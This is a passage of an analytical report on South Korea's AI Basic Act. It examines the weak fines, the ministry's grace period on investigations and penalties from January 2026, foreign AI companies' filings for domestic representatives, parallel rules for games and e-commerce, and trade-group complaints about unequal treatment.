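Most replies to the argument dispute its claim that the fine is the only serious consequence of a violation. Another is bad publicity, since news that the ministry had fined a famous company for hiding its use of AI could hurt the company more than the fine. This is plausible for deepfakes or unfair hiring, which the public understands, but less convincing for failing to appoint a representative in Korea, since few people would stop using a chatbot for that reason.

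Another reply is that the ministry can order a company to stop. A company that earns 100 billion won a year in Korea would lose about 270 million won for each day its service was offline, nine times the maximum fine. But the Act sets the same maximum fine of 30 million won for defying the order, and Article 40 orders are addressed to the AI company, not to the telecoms firms that could block its service. The threat therefore works on companies that would obey an order anyway, including most large companies with staff and customers in Korea. A hostile operator abroad could keep its service running.

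The most substantial reply is that AI companies are also liable under other laws. If a company misuses personal data, the privacy regulator can impose a surcharge based on revenue. People harmed by an AI system can sue for damages, and a breach of the Act could help them show that the company was careless. The privacy law also gives people rights over fully automated decisions, which may help rejected job applicants, for whom the AI Basic Act does little. But Min goes too far in calling the privacy law the only law with enough force to deal with AI. It applies only to personal data, so it does not cover an unlabelled picture of an invented riot or a company's failure to appoint a required representative. It also does little about a high-performance model that could help someone attack a power grid.

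Defenders of the Act can also argue that the fines are deliberately weak. In a January 2026 press release quoted by Park, the ministry described its approach as "minimum necessary regulation" that keeps both duties and sanctions low. Park adds that officials have informally implied they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI, and included the regulatory parts because civic groups and progressive lawmakers would not have supported the bill without them. On this view, the fines are meant to mark a violation and prompt a correction, so comparing them with the EU's misses their purpose.

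The wish for minimal regulation explains the low ceiling on fines and is a reason to have few duties, but it doesn't show that a large company should be able to ignore those duties at almost no cost. Lawmakers could keep the same short list of violations and link the fine to revenue.

A better argument for low fines is that the rules are still unclear. A fine of 3 per cent of revenue for misjudging whether a system is high-impact would be harsh, and might lead some companies to withhold useful services from Korea. The argument is much weaker for the advance notice requirement, which is already clear enough to follow. It will also weaken for the other duties as the ministry and the courts settle what those duties require.

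## The grace period: what is suspended and what is not

For at least one year from 22 January 2026, the ministry will generally not investigate or fine companies under the Act. The companies' duties have still applied since that date, so a company that ignores them during this period is breaking the law.

### How the promise developed

The ministry presented the idea to the presidential AI council on 8 September 2025, along with its first draft of the decree. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reports that officials planned to answer violations with corrective orders and informal guidance before resorting to fines. They had not yet decided how long this approach would last.

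In November, the Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period of "at least one year" for fines in its press release on the formal draft decree. It said it was still collecting opinions on the exact length of the grace period and how to run it. Some critics of the draft wanted the ministry to suspend the duties as well. The ministry refused on 24 December, according to Yoo (2025) in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex. It promised to apply the rules flexibly but kept the start date of 22 January.

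On 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, the ministry announced a wider pause that covered investigations as well as fines. Shin & Kim say it also covers corrective orders, which makes sense because an order normally follows an investigation. Companies that broke the rules would have received orders instead of fines under the September plan, but they normally receive neither under the January version, so the ministry can only advise and persuade them.

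### "At least one year"

The official wording, "at least one year", sets a minimum length for the grace period but no maximum. MLex uses the same phrase to describe the government's decision of January 2026, and 박 repeated it on 29 October without giving an end date. If the ministry keeps its promise, the period, counted from 22 January 2026, will last until at least 21 January 2027.

Some accounts are more definite than the ministry. Cooley describes "a grace period of one year", but the ministry gave one year as a minimum. Min wrote in September 2025 of a "multi-year" period, although the same article acknowledges that the ministry had not yet set a length. Min's version is riskier to rely on, because a company that believed it might put off its preparations until 2028, whereas a company that followed Cooley would at worst be ready too early.

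### Duties that apply without enforcement

People use "grace period" for several arrangements that leave a company in quite different positions:

| Arrangement | Must the company comply now? | Can it face a fine later for what it does now? |
|---|---|---|
| The duty has not yet taken effect | No | No |
| The duty applies, but the agency is not enforcing it | Yes | Possibly |
| The agency has waived the fine | Yes | No |

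Korea's duties for high-impact AI apply now, even though the ministry is not enforcing them, whereas the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI have not yet taken effect. The ministry does not appear to have permanently waived fines for violations during the pause, such as having no domestic representative in 2026.

The ministry contributed to the confusion. Min quotes ministry documents from September 2025 that describe the goal as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The effect may well be the same for a company that worries only about fines, but a true moratorium would also suspend its obligations, and the ministry rejected that option in December.

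Operators of high-impact AI must keep their safety records for five years, so an official who opens an investigation in 2027 could ask for records from 2026. A company that started keeping records only when the grace period ended would have none for 2026. A supplier whose contract requires it to comply with the law is also still bound by that requirement while the ministry is not imposing fines.

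The pause also covers only the ministry's powers under the Act, so it does not stop the privacy regulator from acting or people from suing for damages.

At the November seminar that 김 covered, lawyer Kang Ji-won warned companies not to put off managing risks just because the criteria are unclear. Kang said some were considering a separate "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but don't count as high-impact AI.

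### Whether the ministry can withdraw the promise

The grace period appears to rest on ministry policy alone. No article heading in the official list of the amended Act's contents, published under the name of the Ministry of Science and ICT, refers to one. In its November 2025 release, the ministry listed the draft decree's main provisions without mentioning a grace period, and separately described the pause as a measure it planned to operate. *South Korea unveils draft AI decree, plans to suspend fines* (Yoo, 2025) attributes the pause to the decree, but the ministry's list does not support this. Shin & Kim, writing after the final decree took effect, describe the pause as a decision by the ministry.

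The ministry could therefore change the policy without a vote in the National Assembly or a new presidential decree. It could extend the pause for everyone, keep it only for start-ups, or end it for only some duties.

Ending the grace period early would be harder to defend. Korea's General Act on Public Administration requires agencies to protect people's legitimate and reasonable trust in them, unless doing so would seriously harm the public interest or a third party's interests. Suppose the ministry had cancelled the grace period in June 2026 and, a week later, fined the Dutch company in the earlier example for having no representative. The company could have argued that it had relied on a clear public promise that the grace period would last at least a year. Its argument would have been weaker if the ministry had given several months' notice or had acted because people were being seriously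 hurt.

No company can rely on the same promise to demand a second year, because the ministry has never offered one.

### The exceptions

The ministry can still investigate the worst cases during the grace period. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists these as deaths, human-rights violations and national damage. The International Trade Administration describes the exceptions as cases of "serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations". The phrase "such as" suggests that other kinds of serious harm could also qualify.

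Some cases are easy to classify. If a hospital's AI system wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and the patient dies, the ministry could investigate at once. A shop that does not tell customers its chatbot is AI is unlikely to be investigated or fined until the grace period ends.

Human-rights violations are harder to judge, because the term can cover both a single insult to someone's dignity and nationwide abuse. Suppose the teacher in Daegu had found the fake video of herself in 2026. The video arguably violated her basic rights, but officials might not treat one victim as a serious social problem. If the same tool had produced fake videos of hundreds of teachers, officials could hardly refuse to investigate. Refusing even in the single case would be awkward, because the ministry told lawmakers in 2024 that it needed the investigation power for deepfake crimes.

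Hiring software raises a similar problem. If it systematically rejects women, that is discrimination, which is a human-rights violation in the ordinary sense. But if every plausible claim of discrimination counted as an exception, the grace period would do little to protect companies that provide AI for hiring or lending. The ministry probably means a narrower category, but neither Shin & Kim nor the International Trade Administration gives a definition that settles this.

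It is also unclear whether the exceptions extend to fines. Digital Today and Shin & Kim mention the exceptions only for investigations, while Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* and the International Trade Administration apply them to fines as well. The second reading is more practical. Under the first, the ministry could investigate a fatal accident and order the company to correct its system, but the company could ignore the order without being fined until the pause ended.

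### Fines for conduct during the grace period

Suppose a company ran a recipe chatbot from March to August 2026 without telling users that it was AI, then closed the service. The company violated Article 31(1), and the ministry can fine such violations without first issuing an order. The general five-year limit would allow a fine until August 2031. Could the ministry impose one for this violation after the grace period ends?

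The ministry could argue that it only postponed enforcement, because it insisted that the duties applied when it announced the pause, and "at least one year" refers to the timing of enforcement and doesn't forgive any violations. The company would also struggle to claim that it believed its conduct was lawful, a defence under the general law on fines, because the ministry had publicly refused to suspend the duties.

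The company has the better argument, however. The ministry said the pause was meant to give companies time to prepare, and that time would be of little use if a company could later receive a fine for not complying during the pause. The principle of protecting trust therefore gives the company a serious defence, though it can't be certain of winning without an express waiver or a court ruling.

Korean practice in another field supports the same conclusion. In June 2021, the land ministry introduced a duty to report home leases and announced a one-year grace period for fines. It extended the period three times, until 31 May 2025, and then applied the fines only to leases signed on or after 1 June 2025. The science ministry does not have to follow that example, but companies could reasonably expect similar treatment.

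The question matters less for violations that continue after the pause ends. If the Dutch company still has no representative then, the ministry can fine it for lacking one from that point on, without relying on anything the company did in 2026. The same applies to a chatbot that still lacks a notice.

Companies face little risk of later fines for breaching the duties on labels, safety measures and high-impact AI during the pause. A company can be fined for these breaches only if it defies an order, and the ministry is generally not issuing orders. If a company sold unlabelled deepfakes in 2026 but adds visible labels before the pause ends, the ministry would have little to correct. For these duties, the pause works much like a waiver for companies that fix their breaches before it ends.

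An earlier fine can oblige a small foreign company to appoint a representative. During the pause, hardly any can come under the duty this way, because the ministry is issuing almost no orders or fines.

### What the ministry does instead of enforcing

The main substitute for enforcement is a help desk, which opened at an industry association for AI and software companies on the day the Act took effect. According to The Asia Business Daily's *On Day One of the AI Basic Law, 'On-Site Support' Begins*, specialists from several public institutes take part, including the AI Safety Research Institute. Staff aim to answer ordinary questions within 72 hours on business days and those that need legal review within 14 days. Consultations are confidential in principle, and a company can ask about a possible violation without identifying itself.

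조 reports that the desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, or about 58 a month, not counting telephone calls. Of these, 212 (46 per cent) were about transparency and 117 (25 per cent) were about high-impact status.

These figures show where companies need help, but they are a poor measure of compliance because they cover companies that are at least trying to follow the rules and miss those that have never heard of the Act. The large share of questions about transparency may just reflect how many companies those duties cover. The 117 questions about high-impact status are striking because the ministry thinks very few systems qualify.

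On 28 January 2026, the ministry also explained the Act to more than 200 employees of AI start-ups at a briefing in Seoul, according to Digital Today. It announced a task force to review the Act and the guidelines from February. It had earlier promised to help pay for certification and impact assessments.

The newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported on 17 September 2026 that the ministry is revising the guidelines on identifying high-impact AI systems and on their operators' duties. The ministry aims to publish the new versions in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest.

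The pause could end on 21 January 2027, just as the new guidelines are due. If the guidelines don't appear until June, companies could be open to investigation for five months while the ministry is still rewriting its advice. A hospital software company might redesign its system to meet the current guideline and then have to change it again.

### The argument over a longer pause

Companies asked for a grace period of more than a year long before the Act took effect. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports a call for two to three years at a National Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025. An April 2025 bill to delay enforcement for three years failed, and the ministry has so far not adopted the three-year grace period that lawmaker Hwang Jeong-a sought for start-ups that October.

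The best argument for more time is that the rules were late and remain incomplete. Yoo (2026), in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, criticises the government for not releasing key rules in advance. Companies had seen drafts since September 2025, but the president signed the final decree only one day before it took effect. Nine months later, the ministry still had not published its notices on safety and high-impact AI. An industry official told Digital Today in January that there was "still a lot of confusion" about who the rules covered and when. Much the same complaint came up at the November seminar.

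Some of industry's recent demands, such as the federation's proposals of October 2026, concern the rules more than the timetable. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, praised Korea's emphasis on guidance over punishment in the first year as a model for other countries. That praise supports the pause but gives no reason why one year would be too short.

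The National Human Rights Commission opposed postponing enforcement even before the Act took effect. The main objection to a pause is that it weakens protection for people harmed by AI systems. Someone who loses a job opportunity because of a badly supervised AI system can complain to the ministry, but during the pause the ministry will probably not investigate. The Act offers such people little else. Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the November seminar that the Act deals inadequately with compensation and with how developers and operators should share responsibility for accidents. Jung called for a study of the social and economic effects of new rules before lawmakers add any.

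A longer pause could also prolong the uncertainty that companies complain about. Courts can settle what the Act means only when someone brings a case, and without orders or fines, companies have little to challenge. It would remain unclear, for example, whether the lender with its own screening system is an AI business operator.

The case for extending the grace period is much stronger for high-impact AI and the detailed safety rules, where the ministry has not finished its own work, than for the duties to notify users and appoint a representative. Companies have had ample time to tell users that a chatbot is AI and, if they clearly meet a revenue test, to appoint a representative. A second year without enforcement of these duties would mostly reward companies that did nothing. The ministry could end the pause for those two duties in January 2027 and keep it for the others until some months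 after the new guidelines and notices appear. It could do this without amending the Act, because the pause is ministry policy.

### After 21 January 2027

As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have announced whether it will extend the pause. On 6 November, the presidential AI council approved principles for making the Act the centre of Korea's AI legislation. According to 조's report on the meeting, lawmakers had introduced 477 AI-related bills in the current Assembly.

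Lawmakers proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Some would change the duties that the ministry may soon begin to enforce. One would exempt simple AI editing, such as colour correction, from labelling. Another would add systems that assign work to employees to the list of high-impact AI. A third would require companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do on a user's behalf. None of the proposals that 안 describes would change the length of the grace period.

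A company preparing for 2027 therefore has no confirmed end date for the grace period. The safest assumption is that the ministry could open ordinary investigations from 22 January 2027. The lease-reporting example shows that a late extension is quite possible, but a company that wrongly counts on one may have very little time to appoint a representative or add the missing notices.

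## How far foreign companies have complied

By 7 August 2026, the duty to appoint a domestic representative and notify the ministry had applied for six and a half months. Only one foreign company, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude chatbot, had done both. Google had submitted its notification but still had to correct or add to it, and OpenAI had not completed one, according to ZDNet Korea.

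The duty to appoint a representative is the easiest to track company by company, because companies report each appointment to the ministry. But an appointment is weak evidence of whether a company meets its other duties. Anthropic's filing does not show that its labels meet Article 31, and OpenAI may label its output correctly even without a representative.

### Filings by company

| Company | Position on 7 August 2026 |
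|---|---|
| Anthropic | Had appointed a representative and notified the ministry |
| Google | Had filed and was correcting or completing its filing |
| OpenAI | Had not completed a filing |
| Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Chinese providers | Had not completed a filing, whether or not they needed to |

The last row follows from the statement that Anthropic was the only company to have finished. No later filing appears to have been public by early December, though a company could have filed without announcing it.

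Meta and Microsoft offer AI to Koreans and earn far more than the 1 trillion won that triggers the duty to appoint a representative. The same is true of Alibaba if its AI services have users in Korea. xAI sells subscriptions to its Grok chatbot and probably passes the lower threshold for AI revenue if worldwide revenue counts. It is harder to tell whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek meets a threshold, because it offers its chatbot free and does not publish full accounts. ZDNet Korea gives no total for the companies that need a representative, so one completed filing is not enough to calculate a compliance rate.

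Google's position differs from OpenAI's because, by filing, Google has in effect accepted that it needs a representative. ZDNet Korea does not specify the remaining problem, which could be as minor as a missing telephone number or as serious as naming the wrong company in the group.

Anthropic's case also bears on whether having a Korean subsidiary removes the duty to name a representative. The company opened its Seoul office on 17 June 2026 and planned a local team for sales, technology, policy and operations, ZDNet Korea reported in *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동* (2026). By August it had both a Korean subsidiary and a representative. The ministry says a foreign headquarters that runs its own service should have both. It is unclear whether Anthropic named the subsidiary or someone else as its representative.

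The ministry planned to meet the main foreign AI companies before the end of 2026 to hear why they were late, explain the purpose of the rule and press them to file. No account of such a meeting appears to have been published by early December.

### Why companies have waited

None of the late companies explains its delay in ZDNet Korea's report, but others in the industry describe two possible causes.

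One possible explanation for the missing filings is that the companies already talk to the ministry. A ministry official confirmed that working-level contact with foreign operators was continuing. People in the industry add that the main companies had discussed the Act with the government since before it took effect, and had joined discussions about improving it. They infer that these companies did not see a formal appointment as urgent. The contacts are documented, but their effect on the filings is a plausible guess. It would explain why Anthropic filed and OpenAI did not only if Anthropic had weaker contacts, and nothing suggests that.

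The other explanation is that some companies are timing their filings around expected changes to the rules. Changes have been proposed, but the claim that companies are waiting for them is again only industry opinion. The duty began in January and the bill that would change it came in May, so the bill cannot explain the first four months unless companies knew of it in advance.

The rules could also take a long time to settle. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reported that the presidential AI council confirmed on 6 November that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. More amendments to the Act are therefore likely. If a company files now and has to file again later, the main added cost is another letter, unless it has to end a contract with a law firm and appoint its subsidiary instead.

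The lack of fines is an obvious third explanation, but nobody in the August report offers it. The idea that the pause on fines has delayed filings is an inference from the companies' incentives. Ending the pause may change little, because a 20 million won fine would be tiny for Google or OpenAI. A rush of filings early in 2027 would be some evidence that companies had been waiting for the threat of a fine, though the ministry's reminders could also cause one.

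Difficulty finding a representative is a weak excuse for the largest companies. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had representatives in Korea under the privacy law in 2025, so each could have asked the same law firm or company to take on the AI work.

### The agency study and the Cho bill

In August, the National Information Society Agency put out to contract a study that is to propose how the representative system should run. The researchers will compare Korea's privacy, network and e-commerce laws with one another and with rules in the EU, the United States, China and elsewhere. The agency also wants a procedure for handling filings.

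The decree sets the thresholds, so the government could settle some questions, such as whether worldwide revenue counts, without a new statute. Giving the representative a new task would probably require amending the Act, because the three existing tasks, as 이 describes them, are a closed list.

The bill that Cho In-cheol and other lawmakers introduced in May 2026 would amend the Act itself. It has three proposals on representatives.

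The first would make companies notify the ministry when they change their representative. Suppose a Californian company replaces the Seoul law firm representing it in March. If it does not tell the ministry, a letter the ministry sends in April goes to lawyers who no longer work for the company.

The second would give priority to the foreign company's own Korean subsidiary. This would affect the largest companies most, because they are the most likely to have one. How much it would help depends on what the subsidiary does. A subsidiary with engineers and policy staff can find the right person at headquarters within hours, but one that only sells advertising may know less about the AI than a specialised law firm.

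The third bill would require a named contact and a permanent line of communication, which would help the ministry after a safety incident at night or during a holiday. As ZDNet Korea summarises it, however, the bill sets no deadline for headquarters to answer.

The government regards the appointment required by the present rule as a minimum safeguard that gives regulators and users an official contact in Korea, and as a symbol that the system has taken hold. Working contacts do not fully replace an official one, because they may depend on which employees happen to know each other, and a user with a complaint cannot look them up.

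### Sixteen companies and the privacy law

In September 2018, Korea created its first duty for foreign online services to appoint a representative, to make them more responsible for protecting users. By June 2021, a lawmaker was proposing to tighten it. Kang's *Youngsik Kim Proposes 'Google Proxy Law'* describes his bill, which would stop companies such as Google and Apple from using paper companies as their representatives under the privacy law.

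The rule that a foreign company must appoint its Korean subsidiary as its local representative took effect only in October 2025, and gave companies six months to switch. Before then, the privacy regulator checked which foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries had appointed them. AliExpress, Temu, Airbnb, the Chinese carmaker BYD and the software company Oracle were among those that had. Sixteen others had appointed a law firm or a separate company, and the regulator advised them to switch. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the robot-vacuum maker Roborock and the fashion retailer Shein.

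These companies had appointed representatives that the law then allowed, but the regulator wanted ones closer to the business. Its advice shows that Korean officials had come to distrust using law firms as representatives, which the AI Basic Act still permits. The advice does not establish that the firms had responded badly.

### Foreign game companies

The rule for foreign game companies offers the best evidence so far, because the regulator has counted the companies and visited their representatives. The rule, which took effect in October 2025, was meant mainly to make foreign companies answerable for disclosing the odds in loot boxes, in-game purchases whose contents depend on chance.

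By 10 July 2026, nine months after the rule began, 80 of the 81 foreign game companies required to appoint a domestic representative had done so (김, 2026, *'해외게임사 국내대리인 지정', 시행 9개월···"이행률 99%"*). The Game Rating and Administration Committee, which regulates games, then carried out its first on-site survey, covering 80 companies. It found no breaches of the duty to appoint, no shell companies acting as "ghost" representatives and no unreachable representatives, according to a 30 September report (정, 2026, *게임위 "해외 게임사 80곳 국내 대리인 지정 위반 없어…첫 전수조사 완료"*). By 12 October, all 81 companies had appointed a representative.

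Companies did less well at disclosing odds, even though nearly all had appointed representatives. When the authorities announced the 99 per cent figure in July, they also said that companies were still falling short on some duties, including odds disclosure. The committee told representatives at a briefing the same day that it was increasing its scrutiny. Yoon & Yang's *GRAC Steps Up Enforcement Against Overseas Game Companies* (2026), a note from the law firm also known as Hwawoo, describes rising violations among game companies, though closer inspection may explain part of the rise.

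The rule also did not cover most of the foreign companies that the committee had asked to correct something. 곽 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 해외 게임사 국내대리인 제도 '구멍'…시정 요청 업체 86%는 대상 밖*, gives figures that the lawmaker Kim Jae-won obtained from the committee. It had made such requests to 277 foreign companies in three years, and only 40 (14 per cent) were required to have a representative. Of the 18 foreign companies that had received a formal corrective order, 16 had no representative.

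Part of the cause is the user test, which applies to each game separately and requires 1,000 installations a day in Korea. A studio with twenty games at 900 installations a day each has 18,000 in total but does not meet the test. Kim Jae-won cited a French company below the thresholds that had received 22 correction requests over 19 games, and a Chinese one that had received 30 over six.

The AI Basic Act's user test counts all of an operator's AI users together, so splitting a service into small products should not help a company avoid it. But small companies that cause harm, such as the one behind the Singaporean face-swapping tool, can fall outside the duty under this Act too. Kim Jae-won wants repeated corrections to trigger the duty for game companies. The closest equivalent in the AI Basic Act is the test based on an earlier fine.

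The National Assembly tightened the games rule on 1 October 2026. A foreign company will have to appoint as its representative a Korean company that it set up or, if it has none, one that it controls. It may use an outside company only if it has neither. It must also train the representative and check its work, as iNews24 explained in *해외 게임사 국내대리인 지정 실효성 강화* (2026). If a company has no representative or defies an order about odds, the authorities will be able to have access to its game restricted. The changes take effect six months after promulgation, so not before April 2027.

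According to another iNews24 report, *국내 게임 대리인 지정 실효성 강화* (2026), critics had complained that many appointments were a formality because the old law set no clear qualifications and provided little supervision. This is consistent with the survey's finding of no ghost representatives, because a law firm can have a real office and answer the telephone but still have no influence over the foreign studio it represents.

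### Online shops and platforms from January 2027

A further rule starts on 21 January 2027, under Korea's e-commerce law. It covers foreign online sellers and platforms, and the Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, published guidelines for it on 18 November 2026. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, lists three tests, any one of which is enough:

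1. worldwide sales of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
2. a monthly average of at least 1 million Korean users over the last three months of the previous year;
3. a breach of the e-commerce law that caused or is likely to cause significant harm to consumers, followed by an order to submit reports, data or other material.

The e-commerce user test is much easier to meet than the one in the AI Basic Act, which requires an average of 1 million users a day. A service that 2 million Koreans each use on three days a month averages about 200,000 users a day, so it meets the e-commerce test but not the AI Basic Act's.

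The commission will allow a three-month grace period, to about 21 April, but companies must still appoint a representative by 21 January. An official said companies that fail to comply will face immediate investigations. The commission may plan to investigate from the first day and withhold penalties for three months, but Lee's report does not confirm this. The science ministry's pause generally covers investigations as well as penalties.

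| | AI Basic Act | Games law | E-commerce law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | 22 January 2026 | October 2025 | 21 January 2027 |
| User test | 1 million a day | 1,000 installations a day of one game | 1 million a month |
| Does the representative handle users' complaints? | Not among its tasks | Yes, once the amendment takes effect | Yes |
| Consequence of having none | Fine of 20 million won, currently on hold | Possible loss of access to Korean players, once the amendment takes effect | Investigation |

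OpenAI will probably need a representative under each of the AI, privacy and e-commerce laws. On 28 October, OpenAI, Alibaba and Temu attended a meeting with the Fair Trade Commission about the e-commerce guidelines. OpenAI's Korean subsidiary could probably serve as its representative under both the AI and privacy laws, which would make it easier for officials and users to know whom to contact.

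### Whether a representative brings answers from headquarters

Korean regulators have published more about whether companies have representatives than about what those representatives achieve. The games survey checked that companies had appointed representatives whom officials could reach. Its results do not show how many requests the representatives passed on, how long headquarters took to reply, or whether the replies were useful.

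The other figures for games do not show whether representatives improve compliance. Of the 81 companies that need a representative, 40 had received correction requests, but the requests cover three years and the rule was only a year old, so many of them probably came before the appointments. Of the 18 companies under corrective orders, 16 had no representative, but most of the foreign companies the committee had to correct were outside the rule anyway, and two cases are too few to show how companies with representatives behave. A fair test would compare how quickly the same companies answered before and after they appointed a representative.

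There is even less evidence under the AI Basic Act. Only Anthropic had completed the process by August, and the ministry is generally not investigating anyone, so representatives have had little occasion to obtain documents that headquarters would rather not hand over. Companies that have not completed a filing have kept talking to the ministry. For a large company that wants good relations with the government, the representative may formalise a conversation that would take place anyway.

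이 argues that the representative does more than receive mail, because it must deal with the government on matters of substance and check that documents are accurate. That describes the job well, but a representative can do it only if headquarters cooperates, and Article 36 gives it no way to require that cooperation.

The amended games law deals more directly with companies that don't respond. Officials who suspect a violation will be able to demand documents and fine a company up to 10 million won if it refuses without good reason or submits false ones. The law firm Yulchon, whose analysis iNews24 reported in *대리인 지정 의무 강화 게임법 통과* (2026), expects such demands to cover records of the actual odds and of changes to them. The fine is small, but the company has to answer the request itself, whoever represents it. Cho's bill would make it easier to find the right person to ask, but a deadline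 for headquarters and a penalty for missing it would probably do more to get replies than a rule about who is named as the representative.

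## Whether the Act treats foreign and Korean companies equally

Korean companies fear that the Act will bind them while foreign rivals stay out of the ministry's reach, which Korean commentators call "reverse discrimination". In January 2025, a month after the Act passed, Metro Seoul's *Starting the Preparation of Subordinate Regulations Amid Equity Controversy* reported a dispute over fairness between domestic companies and global technology companies. American industry groups make the opposite complaint, that the rules burden foreign providers more than Korean ones.

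Both complaints could be right, because they concern different kinds of equality. A rule's wording is equal if it gives Korean and foreign companies the same duties, its burden is equal if compliance takes about as much money and effort from each, and its enforcement is equal if the same violation is about as likely to bring the same consequence. The labelling duty, for example, is worded the same for a company in Seoul and one in California. But the Californian company may have to translate its notices into Korean, and the ministry can send inspectors only to the one in Seoul.

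### The Korean complaint

The Korean complaint is correct that officials can inspect offices and seize assets only in Korea. It also depends on the assumptions that foreign companies will therefore ignore the Act and that what they save will give them an advantage over Korean competitors.

The largest foreign companies probably won't ignore the Act, since many have Korean subsidiaries and business customers, and some have premises that officials can inspect. In its December 2025 comments on the draft decree, the BSA, a software trade group, argued that the investigation power burdens companies with data centres, laboratories and offices in Korea most. It feared that a complaint alone could open those sites, and all the information in them, to inspection, and that this would discourage investment. This burden depends on where a company has its premises rather than on its nationality.

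Whether a company has an office in Korea matters little for violations that officials can see from outside, such as a missing notice. Officials may not need Article 40 to act on a missing notice, because the BSA's list of the provisions Article 40 covers leaves out the paragraph on advance notice. But officials can inspect the records of a Korean supplier of hiring software, so it can expect a more thorough investigation than a competitor with no office in Korea.

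High-impact AI is also where companies would save the most money by ignoring the Act, so a foreign supplier that skipped the safeguards could undercut a Korean one that felt it had to comply. Leaving out a notice saves too little to affect competition.

The Act has no enforcement record yet that could test the complaint of unequal treatment. Only one foreign company had completed its representative filing by August 2026, but this doesn't show that foreign companies comply less than Korean ones, which have no such duty. A better test would compare compliance rates for a duty both have, such as telling users that a chatbot is AI. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

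### The representative duty

The American complaint is clearest about Article 36, which ITIF says is "singling out foreign firms". ITIF argues that risk, not a company's location, should trigger oversight. It says the article holds only foreign companies to stricter rules, which is unfair to them and leaves loopholes for Korean ones.

The duty to appoint a representative depends on location. A start-up that Koreans founded in Delaware would need a representative if it met one of the four tests and had no office in Korea. An American company's subsidiary in Seoul would not need one for a service it ran itself.

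But ITIF overstates the difference when it calls the rules for foreign companies stricter, because the duties on notices, labels, safety and high-impact AI apply to Korean companies too. Article 36 requires some foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative so that the ministry has someone to deal with. The ministry can already reach Korean companies at their own addresses, so the article doesn't create a loophole for them.

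The duty does create an extra cost, and a fine of 20 million won that only companies without a Korean office can incur. The cost is trivial for Google but not for a company with little business in Korea. The Brazilian company with forty Korean subscribers has 11 billion won in AI revenue, nearly all of it from Brazil. If a law firm charges 10 million won a year to represent it, the cost is 250,000 won per subscriber, which could be most of what each one pays. A Korean company with the same revenue pays no such fee. This supports changing the thresholds more than abolishing the duty.

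ITIF wants the National Assembly to drop the revenue and user thresholds and make high-impact status the only trigger for both foreign and domestic providers. The provider of a popular image generator would then not have to appoint a representative who has no tasks to perform. But the change would also exempt the provider of a high-performance model that is not high-impact AI, even though one of the representative's three tasks is to submit safety results for such models.

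American companies might have a better legal argument under KORUS, the US-Korea free trade agreement. It generally forbids either country from requiring a service supplier to open a representative office or be resident there as a condition of supplying services across the border. Korea could reply that a company may appoint a law firm as its representative without opening an office, and that a company without a representative may still serve Koreans, though it risks a fine. The CCIA, a technology trade group, invoked KORUS in its 2025 comments on the draft decree, but only against the computation threshold for high-performance AI.

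### The computation threshold

The CCIA argues that training computation is a poor measure of risk. It says the threshold would mostly burden American developers while sparing their Korean and Chinese competitors, which could conflict with Korea's commitments under KORUS and at the World Trade Organization.

The CCIA cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considers comparable to models the rule would cover but that took far less computation to train. This is good evidence that computation is a poor measure, but weaker evidence that the rule favours Korean companies, because DeepSeek is not Korean. Trade law may require a country to treat American suppliers no worse than its own and, as a separate obligation, no worse than those of a third country.

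A neutral threshold can still be discriminatory if it puts foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. But the CCIA describes the safety requirements as "not onerous" and in line with what the industry already does voluntarily, which weakens the claim that the threshold creates such a disadvantage.

The threshold also seems to have burdened no company at first. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), the government believed when the Act took effect that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for high-performance AI. Epoch AI's estimates put two American models above the computation threshold, so the ministry may have relied on the other two conditions or on different figures. Since no Korean model had reached the threshold in early 2026, the first company to come under the rule will probably be American. The CCIA's prediction about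 which companies the rule will cover is therefore plausible, but its claim of discrimination is hard to prove.

### State support

The Act's support measures could also give Korean companies a competitive advantage. Article 17 gives small and medium-sized companies priority for AI support. ITIF criticises this because larger companies do most of the investing. Its objection is about size rather than nationality, since the priority leaves out Samsung as well as Google.

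In practice, most small companies that seek Korean grants will be Korean. Article 22 also lets the government help companies expand abroad, which is of little use to an American company whose foreign market is Korea. The benefits will probably go mainly to Korean companies. This may help them compete, but it does not make the duties in Articles 31 to 36 any heavier for foreign companies.

### What the industry groups asked for

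The CCIA, the BSA and ITIF made proposals in 2025, before the decree was final. The table covers the proposals that concern foreign companies or enforcement.

| Request | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Count only revenue from Korean users towards the representative thresholds | BSA | Not granted |
| Make high-impact status the only trigger for a representative | ITIF | Not granted |
| Make the representative only a contact point, not liable for the company's conduct | BSA | The Act already makes the company answer for its representative, but the three tasks remain |
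| Abandon the computation threshold | CCIA, BSA, ITIF | Not granted |
| Put all three criteria for high-performance AI in the decree | CCIA | Granted |
| Exempt fine-tuned versions of a model from the safety duties | CCIA | No general exemption |
| Let companies keep safety documents unless the ministry investigates actual harm | BSA | Not granted |
| Accept compliance with comparable foreign rules on notice | CCIA | Apparently not granted |
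| Require reasonable grounds for investigations and court approval for inspections | BSA | Apparently not granted |
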